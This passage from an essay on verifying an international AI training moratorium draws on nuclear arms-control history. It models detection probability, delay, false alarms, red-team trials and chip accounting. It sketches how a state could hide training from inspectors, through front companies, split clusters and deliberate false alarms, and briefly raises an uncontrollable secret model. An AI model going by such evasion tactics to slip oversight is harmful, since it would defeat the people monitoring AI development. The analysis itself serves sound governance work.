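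By February the American figure was seven. In April a press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited unnamed sources on a new British and American offer, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

Better seismology may explain part of the fall. The Harvard Crimson argued in 1963 that recent advances had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted. But the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials within the Kennedy administration, who had access to the same science, disagreed over how many inspections were necessary. An essay on AI agreements in War on the Rocks concludes that the figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

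A hypothetical example shows why seismologists could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occurred in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 53% chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better. A seismologist could calculate these odds but could not say which was good enough. SIPRI contrasts a demand for a 90% chance of detecting a secret test with the view that a 30% chance would be enough to deter one. In this example, three visits would almost meet the 30% standard.

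The number was one obstacle, but in his letter Kennedy also disputed where to put automatic seismic stations and whether inspectors could visit areas without earthquakes. He promised not to use inspections to gather other intelligence, but Khrushchev had little reason to trust that promise.

In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests, an alternative the Western powers had long favored (ADST 2016, an oral history archive of American diplomacy). Leaving them out removed the need for on-site inspections, and negotiators finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union then kept testing underground for decades.

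AI negotiators could escape a deadlock in the same way, by dropping whatever they cannot verify. An agreement that covered only clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents would need far fewer intrusive searches, but it would also let anyone legally reach 10^26 FLOP by running 10,000 chips for nine and a half months. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout even though it exempted underground tests. An AI agreement with a similar exemption would achieve little if the exempt clusters could train the models the parties feared.

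### What makes an AI violation significant

Adequate verification and Nitze's criterion both depend on how "significant" is defined. SIPRI reports that Americans argued throughout the 1970s over what counted as a significant military risk, and that their answers depended on how much they thought a small lead in weapons mattered. AI negotiators could define "significant" in at least three ways.

The simplest definition of a violation is any training run above the compute cap. Inspectors can measure a run's compute, at least roughly, and nobody has to predict what the model will be able to do. But this definition treats a trivial excess the same as a huge one, and it ignores dangerous runs below the cap.

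A second definition is a run that produces a model able to change the balance of power, for example by defeating a rival's cyber defenses or making its weapons much less useful. This is closest to what Brown and Nitze meant, but it is hard to apply in time. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a government that discovers the change after training ends may be too late to reverse it.

The third definition is a run that produces a model able to automate AI research. Such a model might not threaten anyone by itself, but its owner could use it to design training methods that need fewer chips for later models. This definition gives earlier warning than one based on military advantage. But companies automate research gradually, so the parties would have to choose a threshold, such as a model that can complete most research projects without human help.

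A workable definition could combine them by treating a violation as significant if it could give the violator a model that automates most AI research or overcomes another party's defenses, before the other parties can stop the project or cancel its advantage. The parties would translate this definition into an amount of training computation for inspectors to use, and would lower that amount as algorithms improved. Exceeding the agreement's cap would still be a violation, but not automatically a significant one.

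The cap limits how much compute honest developers may use, while the significance threshold is the size of secret training run that inspectors must be able to detect. The parties could set a cap of 10^24 FLOP and judge the inspectors by their ability to find a secret run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, depending on where they thought the danger began. If the threshold were too high, inspectors could meet the standard while missing a catastrophic run, but if it were too low, they would have to search for clusters they had little hope of finding.

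### A small overrun, a hidden cluster and a better algorithm

The first case is a declared run that exceeds a 10^24 FLOP cap by 5%. On 10,000 H100s, the excess takes about three and a half hours. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it is equivalent to about 16 days of algorithmic progress. Inspectors whose measurements could be off by 10% could not reliably tell this run from a lawful one. That would not matter under the adequate standard, because nobody gains much from an extra 5%.

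Reagan's officials would have objected that a state may use small violations to test whether anyone will enforce the rules. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that Soviet violations did not matter because the gains were small, and cited a new missile it considered a breach of SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The objection has some force, because an operator who disables a meter to gain 5% more computation has shown that it is willing to deceive, and that matters more than the extra computation.

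The sensible response to a small overrun is to ask the operator to explain it, because sanctions for every 5% discrepancy would punish measurement errors along with cheating. Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University for a mock Senate hearing, argues that a government does not need courtroom proof before raising a concern, and that the other side's answer is evidence. Inspectors would have more confidence in an operator who opened the logs and corrected a faulty meter, and a reason to look further if the operator refused.

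A hidden cluster is a much more serious test. In a year, 10,000 H100-equivalents could deliver about 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP, roughly 130 times the cap. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors who found the cluster in the eleventh month would have detected a significant violation too late. They could seize the chips, but the violator might already have copied the weights elsewhere.

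The Mershon Center paper estimated that a major new nuclear weapons program took at least ten years, whereas a prohibited AI project might last only a year or two, leaving inspectors less time to detect it. The weapons program also had to pass through four stages: development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be about 6%, assuming the chances were independent. An AI violator also has to obtain chips, supply power, hire staff and run the training, but a single front company might conceal all four activities. If one deception hid them all, the chance of escaping detection could stay near 50%.

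The third case is a lawful run that becomes dangerous because of a new algorithm. A developer trains a model with 9 x 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap, using a method 100 times more efficient than anyone else's. The result could match a run of 9 x 10^25 FLOP with older methods. Even perfect verification would find no violation, because the run stayed below the cap. War on the Rocks treats this as a separate problem from hidden clusters.

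Nuclear arms control had a similar problem. SIPRI notes that the United States did not have many more nuclear weapons in 1984 than in 1960, but that they had become far more accurate, reliable and mobile. Counting only warheads would have missed the most important change.

The parties could bring the third case within the agreement by requiring developers to report large efficiency gains and test models during training. Continuing a run after a test showed a dangerous ability would then be a violation, even below the cap. But a developer would still have to be honest about the algorithm, or inspectors would have to examine the model, so computing limits alone cannot meet a standard that concerns capability.

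### Whether one violation could be decisive

Brown could tolerate small violations because each superpower already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Ten hidden weapons would matter a great deal to a country whose rival had 50, but very little when both had 5,000. One proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material would have counted as adequately verifiable if monitoring could detect secret production of more than 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. Production just under that limit could have gone unnoticed and supplied enough material for at least 1,000 weapons.

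Brown himself warned that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. So even under nuclear parity, the public might not have accepted what military planners could tolerate. SIPRI adds that demands for verification became stricter between 1961 and the mid-1980s, although arsenals grew. The demands should have fallen if only military considerations had mattered.

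The reasoning behind nuclear verification standards might not apply to a secret AI model. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no such basis. If a violator used its secret model to automate research and stayed permanently ahead, one successful violation would be decisive.

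How reliable verification must be depends on what a violator stands to gain and lose. Suppose it gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, and the other parties catch and stop the violation with probability *q*. The violator expects to benefit from cheating when (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, so deterring it requires *q* to exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is 40% of the loss, a 30% chance of being stopped is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%, and if it is 99 times the loss, 99%. The disagreement in nuclear arms control over whether 30% or 90% is enough can therefore reflect different beliefs about the gain as much as different attitudes to risk.

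If one violation could be decisive, Brown's double bind fails, because a project small enough to hide might still be worth any political risk. Penalties after the fact would also lose much of their force, since the violator might be strong enough to ignore them. Nitze's criterion would be the minimum standard, so the other parties would have to stop the project before it produced the model. They would also need a high probability of detecting even quite small clusters. This would probably delay the end of a moratorium for a long time.

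The same belief would make an agreement harder to reach. A state that expected to win a permanent lead would have little reason to accept monitoring, as the War on the Rocks essay notes, even though a state that expected to lose would badly want monitoring.

But a decisive prize does not justify demanding near-certainty, because Brown's question about the alternative still applies. Extending a halt would prevent dangerous declared runs and make it harder to disguise a forbidden run as a lawful one, but it would not remove a hidden cluster that inspectors had failed to find. The parties should therefore compare the danger of a secret project during a halt with the danger after training resumes. If the two are almost equal, doubt about hidden clusters is a weak reason to extend the halt, although the danger of the declared models may still be a strong one.

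If a lead in AI is instead temporary, because rivals copy the method or catch up within months, a violator gains some money and military advantage but no lasting control. A moderate chance of detection could then deter cheating, diplomats could deal with small violations, and training could resume with much cruder monitoring. War on the Rocks describes an agreement that would suit this situation. Under it, each side declares its large training runs, mainly so that neither surprises the other.

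There is some evidence that a lead in AI would be temporary. By one estimate, Chinese companies are only six to seven months behind American ones. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, at first hoped the American monopoly on nuclear weapons could force the Soviet Union to accept American plans for the postwar world. By 1945, as SIPRI recounts, he had given up that hope and wanted to negotiate with Moscow. Neither example settles whether a lead would last once AI research is fully automated, because nuclear weapons did not design better nuclear weapons, and today's AI companies have not fully automated their research.

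Even if no state could gain a permanent lead, a secret training run might produce a model that its makers could not control, which would be decisive for everyone, including the violator. A government that understood this would have no reason to cheat, but penalties would do little to deter one that overestimated its ability to control the model.

Given this uncertainty, it makes sense for the parties to treat a secret run that could automate AI research as potentially decisive, and to demand a high probability of stopping it. They can be much more relaxed about small overruns. This is a demanding form of adequate verification, but it does not require inspectors to prove that nobody has broken any rule.

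### Writing a usable standard

Words such as "adequate" leave too much room to change the test later. In the 1970s, American experts graded their confidence in verification from high to very low and avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested an absolute (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Yet the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with the SALT agreements, and the Reagan administration emphatically rejected those agreements on the basis of the same evidence, according to SIPRI's *Conclusion*. A future government could likewise reinterpret existing evidence about an AI agreement, either to leave the agreement or to keep a halt in place.

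A more usable standard has five parts. The numbers here are examples:

- *A named violation:* a secret project able to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, which takes about 8,000 H100-equivalents or more.
- *A probability:* at least a 90% chance of detecting it.
- *A time limit:* a confirmed finding within a third of the time the project needs to finish.
- *An error rate:* no more than one false accusation against a compliant state in five years.
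- *A tested response:* exercises showing that the parties can stop the project within another third of its duration.

The time limit is a fraction of the training time because larger clusters finish sooner. A project with 8,000 H100-equivalents needs about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors would have four months. A project with 100,000 needs 29 days, so they would have less than ten days. A fixed four-month deadline would let violators with the largest clusters finish training before it expired.

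The standard needs to specify a false-alarm rate as well as a detection probability, because inspectors could reach almost any detection probability by treating every large building as suspicious. SIPRI warns that a verification system that puts too much emphasis on catching violations accumulates ambiguities and suspicions and undermines confidence in the treaty.

Parties would have to define the violation first, since the other four parts depend on it. Soviet negotiators often made a similar argument. In the late 1950s, ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared early talks about verification to arguing over which mothballs would best preserve the skin of a bear that was still in the woods. The Americans replied that nobody should agree to a ban without knowing whether anyone could check it. AI negotiators could meet both concerns by agreeing on a provisional definition of a violation, testing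 whether inspectors can detect it, and then revising the definition or the inspection system.

The verification system would also have to be tested against the rules that will apply after the halt. SIPRI concluded that total bans are easier to verify than limits, and that a nuclear weapons freeze would lose this advantage once it allowed exceptions. Because algorithms keep improving, the violation named in the standard also needs a review date.

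The decision would still be political whichever of these numbers were used. One government might want 99% where another would accept 70%, just as one wanted seven inspections and another offered three. But setting the figures before the halt would at least make any later change of standard visible.

The tested response addresses a weakness in the older definitions. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique of SALT II, accused the Carter administration of ignoring the problems of defining a violation and enforcing compliance. Many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s believed that their government would lack the military means or the political will to respond even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating, so they did not think better monitoring could fix the treaties (Congressional Research Service). An AI regime would have the same problem if the parties found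 a hidden cluster in a week but then spent a year deciding what to do.

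## Detection probability, delay and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a monitoring system works. Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a violation of a given size within a given time. Detection delay is the time between the start of the violation and a confirmed finding. The false alarm rate is the share of lawful activity that inspectors flag. If inspectors act on weaker evidence, they catch more violations and do so sooner, but they also flag more innocent operators.

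### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, works with all three numbers and defines them in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). It starts from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb:

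| Diverted material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These estimates of conversion time assume that the state has already built its factories, tested its processes and made every non-nuclear part. They help determine how often inspectors need to check. The agency's traditional timeliness goals were to detect a diversion within about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for irradiated fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A month is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal, so inspectors could detect a diversion too late even under the nuclear system.

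When inspectors test whether material is missing, the IAEA generally accepts a false alarm probability of about 1%. For sampling, it commonly uses target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. The actual probability may be lower than the target because inspectors have to both select a falsified item and recognize that it is falsified.

Similar sampling would work in a declared data center. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and the operator has secretly moved 100 of them to forbidden training. Inspectors who picked servers at random would have to check about 22 for a 20% chance of picking at least one of them, about 70 for a 50% chance, and about 230 for a 90% chance. If their test recognized a diverted server only four times in five, checking 230 would give them about an 84% chance of detecting one. But inspectors need a complete list of servers to sample from, and nobody has such a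 list for hidden sites.

### An equivalent for AI training

The counterpart of a significant quantity would be an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, and that of conversion time would be the time a violator needs to finish a run of that size. If the parties were as cautious as the IAEA, they would assume that the violator already had its data, code and staff ready.

Verification would also require a way to account for computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one for known data centers. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks it, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator must then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Those chip-hours correspond to plutonium missing from a nuclear plant's accounts.

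Nuclear inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over time. An operator that used a whole site of 100,000 H100s for a forbidden training run could similarly reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If it diverted only 1% of the site's computing, it would need about eight years. Inspectors would need fast alarms to catch abrupt diversion and accurate accounts of computing use to catch protracted diversion.

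The comparison fails in two ways. The significant quantity for plutonium stays about the same from year to year, whereas the AI threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Inspectors who discover a diversion of plutonium late may also still be able to recover the metal, but if they discovered a prohibited training run late, they could never be sure of finding every copy of the model.

### Choosing when to raise an alarm

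Suppose inspectors estimate every week how much of a declared site's computing they can account for. Their estimate typically errs by 1% of the site's total (one standard deviation, in statistical terms). The operator secretly diverts 3%. The inspectors have to decide how large a gap in the accounts should trigger an alarm:

| Gap that triggers an alarm | False alarm rate per weekly test | Chance of catching the 3% diversion in one week |
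|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 5% | 91% |
| 2.3% | 1% | 75% |
| 3.1% | 0.1% | 46% |

Inspectors could avoid this choice by averaging four weeks of results. The typical error would halve, and with a false alarm rate of 0.1% they would catch the diversion more than 99% of the time. But at a site with 100,000 H100s, the 3,000 diverted chips would perform about 3 x 10^24 FLOP in those four weeks. That is three times a cap of 10^24 FLOP but 3% of a cap of 10^26, so the wait would be acceptable only under the higher cap.

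Averaging also helps only if the errors vary from week to week. If a miscalibrated meter reads 2% low every week, more data only makes the inspectors more confident in the wrong answer.

### How much delay the parties can afford

The parties stop a violation in time only if

time to alarm + time to confirm + time to decide + time to stop < breakout time.

Suppose the first alarm takes 30 days, confirmation 30, a decision 45 and the shutdown 15, for a total of 120 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the parties would shut it down about 170 days before it got there. The same cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. With 100,000 H100s, the violator would reach 10^26 FLOP about three months before the shutdown was complete.

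The meaning of "real-time" monitoring therefore depends on the cap. For a three-day run, inspectors would need data every few hours and authority to cut the power without consulting anyone. For a 290-day run, monthly reports might be enough if governments decided quickly.

Breakout time begins with the first violation, which may happen long before training starts. If a violator first has to divert chips and build a secret site, inspectors also have those months to detect the violation. They would not have that extra time if the state had finished the site before joining the agreement.

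The IAEA calculates the chance of detecting an event partly from how often inspectors look and how long traces of the event remain. Suppose inspectors visit a site on one random day in every 30, and the operator carries out a three-day training run. The inspectors have about a 10% chance of being there during the run. If a sealed power meter kept records for two months, they would see signs of the run at their next visit. This would raise the detection probability, but detection would still come too late because the model would already exist.

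Discoveries that come too late to stop a training run should not count toward readiness. Suppose a hidden cluster has a 10% chance of discovery each month and needs nine and a half months to finish its run. The chance of discovery before the run ends is 63%. If the parties need three months to confirm the finding and respond, they must discover the cluster within the first six and a half months, and the chance of that is 50%.

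### Six layers of detection

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, whose combined chance of detecting a violation depends on how independent they are. If each layer has a 30% chance of detecting a violation and they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7^6, or about 12%, so together they have about an 88% chance of detecting it. If the layers are fully correlated, so that whatever defeats one defeats the rest, the combined chance is only 30%.

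Chips that never entered the register would have no network taps or sensors attached, so a hidden site could escape several layers at once. If only the three layers based on people still worked, each with a 30% chance of detection, the combined chance would be 66%. Even those layers might fail together, because a violator that recruited a small, loyal staff and housed them on site would leave inspectors with few people to interview and few potential whistleblowers.

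Splitting a hidden project among several sites makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more sites to find. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of finding one cluster of 10,000 chips but only a 15% chance of finding a cluster of 1,000. If a violator uses ten of the smaller clusters, the chance that inspectors find at least one is still 80%. If the chance per cluster were 5%, it would be 40%. But finding one of the ten removes only a tenth of the violator's chips, unless records or staff at that site lead inspectors to the others.

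### The burden of false alarms

Even with a 1% false alarm rate, most alarms would be false if inspectors ran many tests and violations were rare. If they tested 1,000 lawful sites every week, they would run 52,000 tests a year and get about 520 false alarms. If there were also one real violation, which they had a 90% chance of catching during the year, only about one alarm in 580 would be true.

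A thousand is a plausible number of sites for the largest data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100-equivalents need. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 sites used more than 100 kilowatts. At the same error rate, testing all of these sites weekly would produce 5,200 to 15,600 false alarms a year.

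Follow-up checks can remove most false alarms. Suppose a second, independent test clears 99% of innocent sites and detects 95% of real violations. About five false alarms a year would remain, and the probability that a remaining alarm was true would rise from 0.17% to 14%. A third such test would raise that probability to 94%. All three tests together would detect 81% of violations, compared with 90% for the first alone. If each follow-up took two weeks, the two would take 28 of the 29 days that 100,000 H100s need to reach 10^26 FLOP.

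A second test is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first, such as the declared code instead of the power use. Repeating the first test would achieve less, because a lawful operator with an unusual workload might trigger the same alarm every week, and fifty alarms would be no stronger evidence of a violation than one.

An alarm is also much less serious than an accusation. If the parties tolerated no more than one false accusation in five years, investigators would have to clear all but one of about 2,600 false alarms, an error rate of no more than 0.04%.

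### What it takes to deter cheating

The deterrence threshold is still *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the violator's gain from success and *L* is its loss from failure. If the probability *q* that the other parties stop and punish the violator is below this threshold, its expected gain from cheating exceeds its expected loss.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the threshold is 25%, so even six fully correlated layers with a combined detection probability of 30% would deter the violator. With a gain of 1,000 and the same loss, the threshold rises to 97%, and six independent layers with a 30% detection probability each would not be enough. The parties could then improve every layer to about 45%, or raise the penalty from 30 to about 135.

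This calculation assumes that the parties punish only violators. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposal for monitoring data centers whose operators the verifier distrusts, correctly objects that the argument "only works if a flag means cheating". If the parties wrongly punish an innocent state with probability *f*, that state expects to lose *fL*, so cheating is worthwhile whenever *q* is below (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, a 10% risk of wrongful punishment raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 25% to 32.5%, and a 50% risk raises it to 62.5%. Inspectors who try to raise the detection probability by accusing states on weak evidence could therefore weaken deterrence.

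### Published estimates for covert projects

No published study seems to estimate how many months a covert AI project would run before another state found it. The closest estimates concern how many chips a state could hide.

For *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development, the AI Futures Project estimated how much AI computing China could secretly divert. According to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the project, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence". This assumes that China prepared competently for a year before the agreement and that the United States carried out its side competently. The discussion also quotes a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which makes no allowance for later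 detection and applies to a future in which the world has many more chips than now.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the largest data centers are hard to hide because of their size, and customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others should lead investigators to most of the remaining chips. The project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

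These figures are indirect evidence about delay. They allow for a diversion that lasts a year without producing clear proof, although American officials might well suspect it sooner. Running efficiently together, 1.5 million H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days, so under a cap anywhere near that level, inspectors would have to find the chips before training began. The estimates are based on modeling and judgment, and according to the post, team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

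A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes another estimate from the scenario, that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. This estimate combines two chances, so it is not a detection probability. For example, a project with a 50% chance of staying hidden and an 18% chance of then moving fast enough would have a 9% chance of doing both. The AI Futures Project concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile, but that depends on the stakes. Even if every failure brought the full penalty, a 10% chance of success would justify cheating for a state that stood to gain more than nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure.

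The reader argues that China would benefit anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would also get this benefit by complying, so it is a reason to sign but not to cheat. If discovery ended the agreement, China would lose the benefit, which would make getting caught worse.

Chip smuggling provides some evidence of how often real concealment is detected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The public evidence therefore covers about 45% of the smuggled computing power if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the total is 1.6 million.

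The smuggling figures do not give a detection probability for an AI treaty. Smugglers moved the chips in many separate deals, which gave investigators many chances to find some of them, and no international inspectorate was looking. The evidence also emerged after the chips had left, sometimes through criminal cases that take a long time to build. Still, the figures show that finding a large part of a hidden stock can leave a dangerous amount behind. In the median estimate, about 360,000 H100-equivalents left no public trace. Combined in one efficient cluster, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about eight days.

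### Measuring the rates before declaring readiness

The parties could replace some of this guesswork with trials. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs, perhaps through voluntary commitments by companies, and for red teaming, in which people try to defeat the system as a violator would. They suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a government contest could form the red teams. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* invites critics to attack its design on paper, which takes few resources and may expose flaws before anyone builds hardware.

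A blind trial would go further, because the inspectors would not know where or when a violation would take place, or whether there would be one at all. It could run as follows:

1. An independent organizer secretly assigns forbidden training runs to some data centers, and unusual but lawful work to others.
2. The red team gets realistic equipment, full knowledge of the monitoring system and a reward for escaping detection.
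3. The inspectors do their normal work, and the organizer notes the time of every alarm and of every confirmed or dismissed finding.
4. The red team studies its failures and tries again with new methods.

The first three steps would give estimates of all three measures. The fourth would show how quickly the estimates go out of date once violators learn how the system works.

Such trials need many repetitions. If inspectors caught 27 of 30 hidden runs, the best estimate of their detection probability would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 73% and 98%. To show with 95% confidence that it was at least 90%, they would have to catch 29 runs in a row. To show that it was at least 97%, the threshold in the example with a gain of 1,000, they would need to catch 99 in a row. Showing with the same confidence that the false alarm rate was below 1% would take 299 lawful tests without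 an alarm.

An average score can also hide a method that inspectors never catch. Suppose the red team tries ten methods equally often, and the inspectors always catch nine of them and never the tenth. Their score is 90%, but a state that discovers the tenth method can keep cheating without being caught. The organizer should report the score for each method and judge readiness by the lowest.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe an early test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is useful evidence about the size at which satellite searches begin to fail, but it comes from a single analysis and provides little evidence about deliberately disguised data centers. A search of a whole country would also produce many false alarms. If the program examined a million buildings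 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to investigate 1,000 buildings that weren't data centers.

Detection of hidden sites is the hardest part to test. The United States and China could each hide an agreed dummy cluster on its own territory and challenge the other to find it, but their intelligence agencies might refuse because finding it would reveal what they can see. A red team also cannot easily imitate engineers who are loyal to their government or afraid of it, so trials would test whistleblowing and interviews less well than sensors. Estimates of the probability of detecting covert projects would still rest partly on judgment, and a government declaring readiness should say how much.

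### Acting on ambiguous findings

Most alarms will not prove at first whether a violation occurred. The strength of evidence needed depends on how the parties plan to respond. Suppose a response would prevent harm *B* if the suspicion is right and cause harm *C* if it is wrong. It is worth taking when the probability of a violation exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). Switching off the suspected chips for a week might cause 1 unit of harm if the operator is innocent and prevent 99 if the operator is guilty, so any probability above 1% would justify it. Sanctions that would cause as much harm if the suspicion is wrong as they would prevent if it is right would require a probability above 50%.

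In the example with 1,000 sites, the chance of a violation after the first alarm is 0.17%, which justifies little more than questioning the operator. If one independent follow-up also indicates a violation, the chance rises to 14%, enough to switch the chips off while inspectors continue. If a second does too, it rises to 94%, and the parties could reasonably consider sanctions. They could agree on these steps before the first alarm, so that they would not have to negotiate each one while a training run continued.

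The IAEA, which inspects nuclear programs, can consult a state and then seek a special inspection with wider access if routine inspections and the state's explanations do not give it enough information. For a state with the fullest inspection arrangements, the agency's most favorable conclusion rests on having evaluated all the information it has and found no indication of diversion or undeclared activity. An AI inspectorate could word its findings the same way and publish the number of open questions with them.

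A state can also keep a finding ambiguous by refusing to answer. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation, or could make the refusal itself a violation. The presumption is useful against a violator who is stalling if it comes with a deadline, since a month of correspondence would be too long for a training run that takes 29 days. But a government may have honest reasons to keep inspectors out of a building, such as military work unrelated to AI. The parties could let it choose between admitting inspectors under managed access and letting them confirm that the suspected chips are switched off.

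A patient violator might produce false alarms on purpose by running strange but lawful work until inspectors stopped taking its alarms seriously, and then start the forbidden run. Inspectors could guard against this by counting each operator's alarms. If a lawful site has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, it will average about one every two years. The chance that any of 1,000 such sites would have six or more in a year through random error is under 2%, so an operator with six warrants a visit even if it has explained every one.

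## Whether all the chips can be found and tracked

Inspectors can only sample data centers they know about. A complete register of chips would help them detect the others by showing that chips are missing, even if no one knows where to look. If the register lists 2 million chips in a country and inspectors can count only 1.9 million, they know that 100,000 are somewhere else.

### How chip accounting works

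Chip accounting would combine five checks:

1. Factories report every finished chip, and inspectors compare the reports with the materials the factories used.
2. Chip makers, server makers and distributors report who bought each chip and where they shipped it.
3. Software or circuitry on installed chips reports their identity and approximate location.
4. Inspectors visit data centers and count the chips.
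5. Accountants compare the count with the total that the records predict.

The final comparison works like a balance sheet. Here is one for an invented country:

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 2,000,000 |
| Imports | + 600,000 |
| Domestic production | + 200,000 |
| Exports | − 100,000 |
| Certified destruction | − 50,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,650,000 |
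| Inspectors' count | 2,620,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |

The gap of 30,000 H100s is only 1.1% of the expected stock, but that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a day and 10^26 in about three months. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as chips scrapped without a certificate.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which often moves through a plant as a liquid or powder and can't be measured without some error. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so the records can in principle match exactly, and each missing chip can be traced to its last known owner. The least reliable figures in the table are those for the opening stock and domestic production. The opening stock is uncertain because no international body registered existing chips when companies sold them, and a cheating government could understate domestic production.

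A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away but cannot make it look closer. The check only works on chips that answer, so when one stops answering, inspectors have to find out whether it has failed or someone has moved it.

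### New chips

New chips are the easier half of the problem because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates processor manufacturing, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare memory deliveries with the number of registered processors. If the memory makers had delivered enough for 1.1 million processors but the register listed only 1 million, inspectors would know to ask about the other 100,000.

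Scher and colleagues propose that each state update its register at least every 90 days, listing the location, type and serial number of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit. States would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could write off a chip and then repair it.

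A chipmaker may know exactly how many chips it made and still be wrong about who they are for. TSMC made processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei after another company ordered them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies put the number at more than two million. The US Commerce Department now requires factories and packaging plants to get a license before transferring certain advanced chips whose designers it has not approved or authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

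China's own production is harder for outsiders to count. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Such estimates rest on guesses about how many working chips each wafer yields. Inspectors inside the factories could count the working chips instead. A chip factory would be much harder to hide than a data center, because it would take years to build and would need specialized machines from a handful of suppliers.

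Tracking new production would quickly reduce the share of chips that are unregistered. The world's stock may have tripled in 2026, from 15 million to 45 million H100-equivalents. If so, tracking that year's output would have put two-thirds of the total on the register. But the older 15 million would still be unregistered, and their share would not fall if a moratorium also stopped chip production.

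### The existing stock

Scher and colleagues propose to find existing chips by first requiring owners to declare every cluster above the limit. Investigators would then check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

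Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but only in monitored buildings. Most data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with added security. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of shared sites. Governments could offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated, or buy the chips, including broken ones.

A government searching its own territory could demand complete sales records. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could instead spot-check limited samples of those records. Spot checks work well for finding widespread false entries, but they cannot find chips missing from the records, so inspectors would also need an independent total from the manufacturers.

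### What Nvidia and the US government track now

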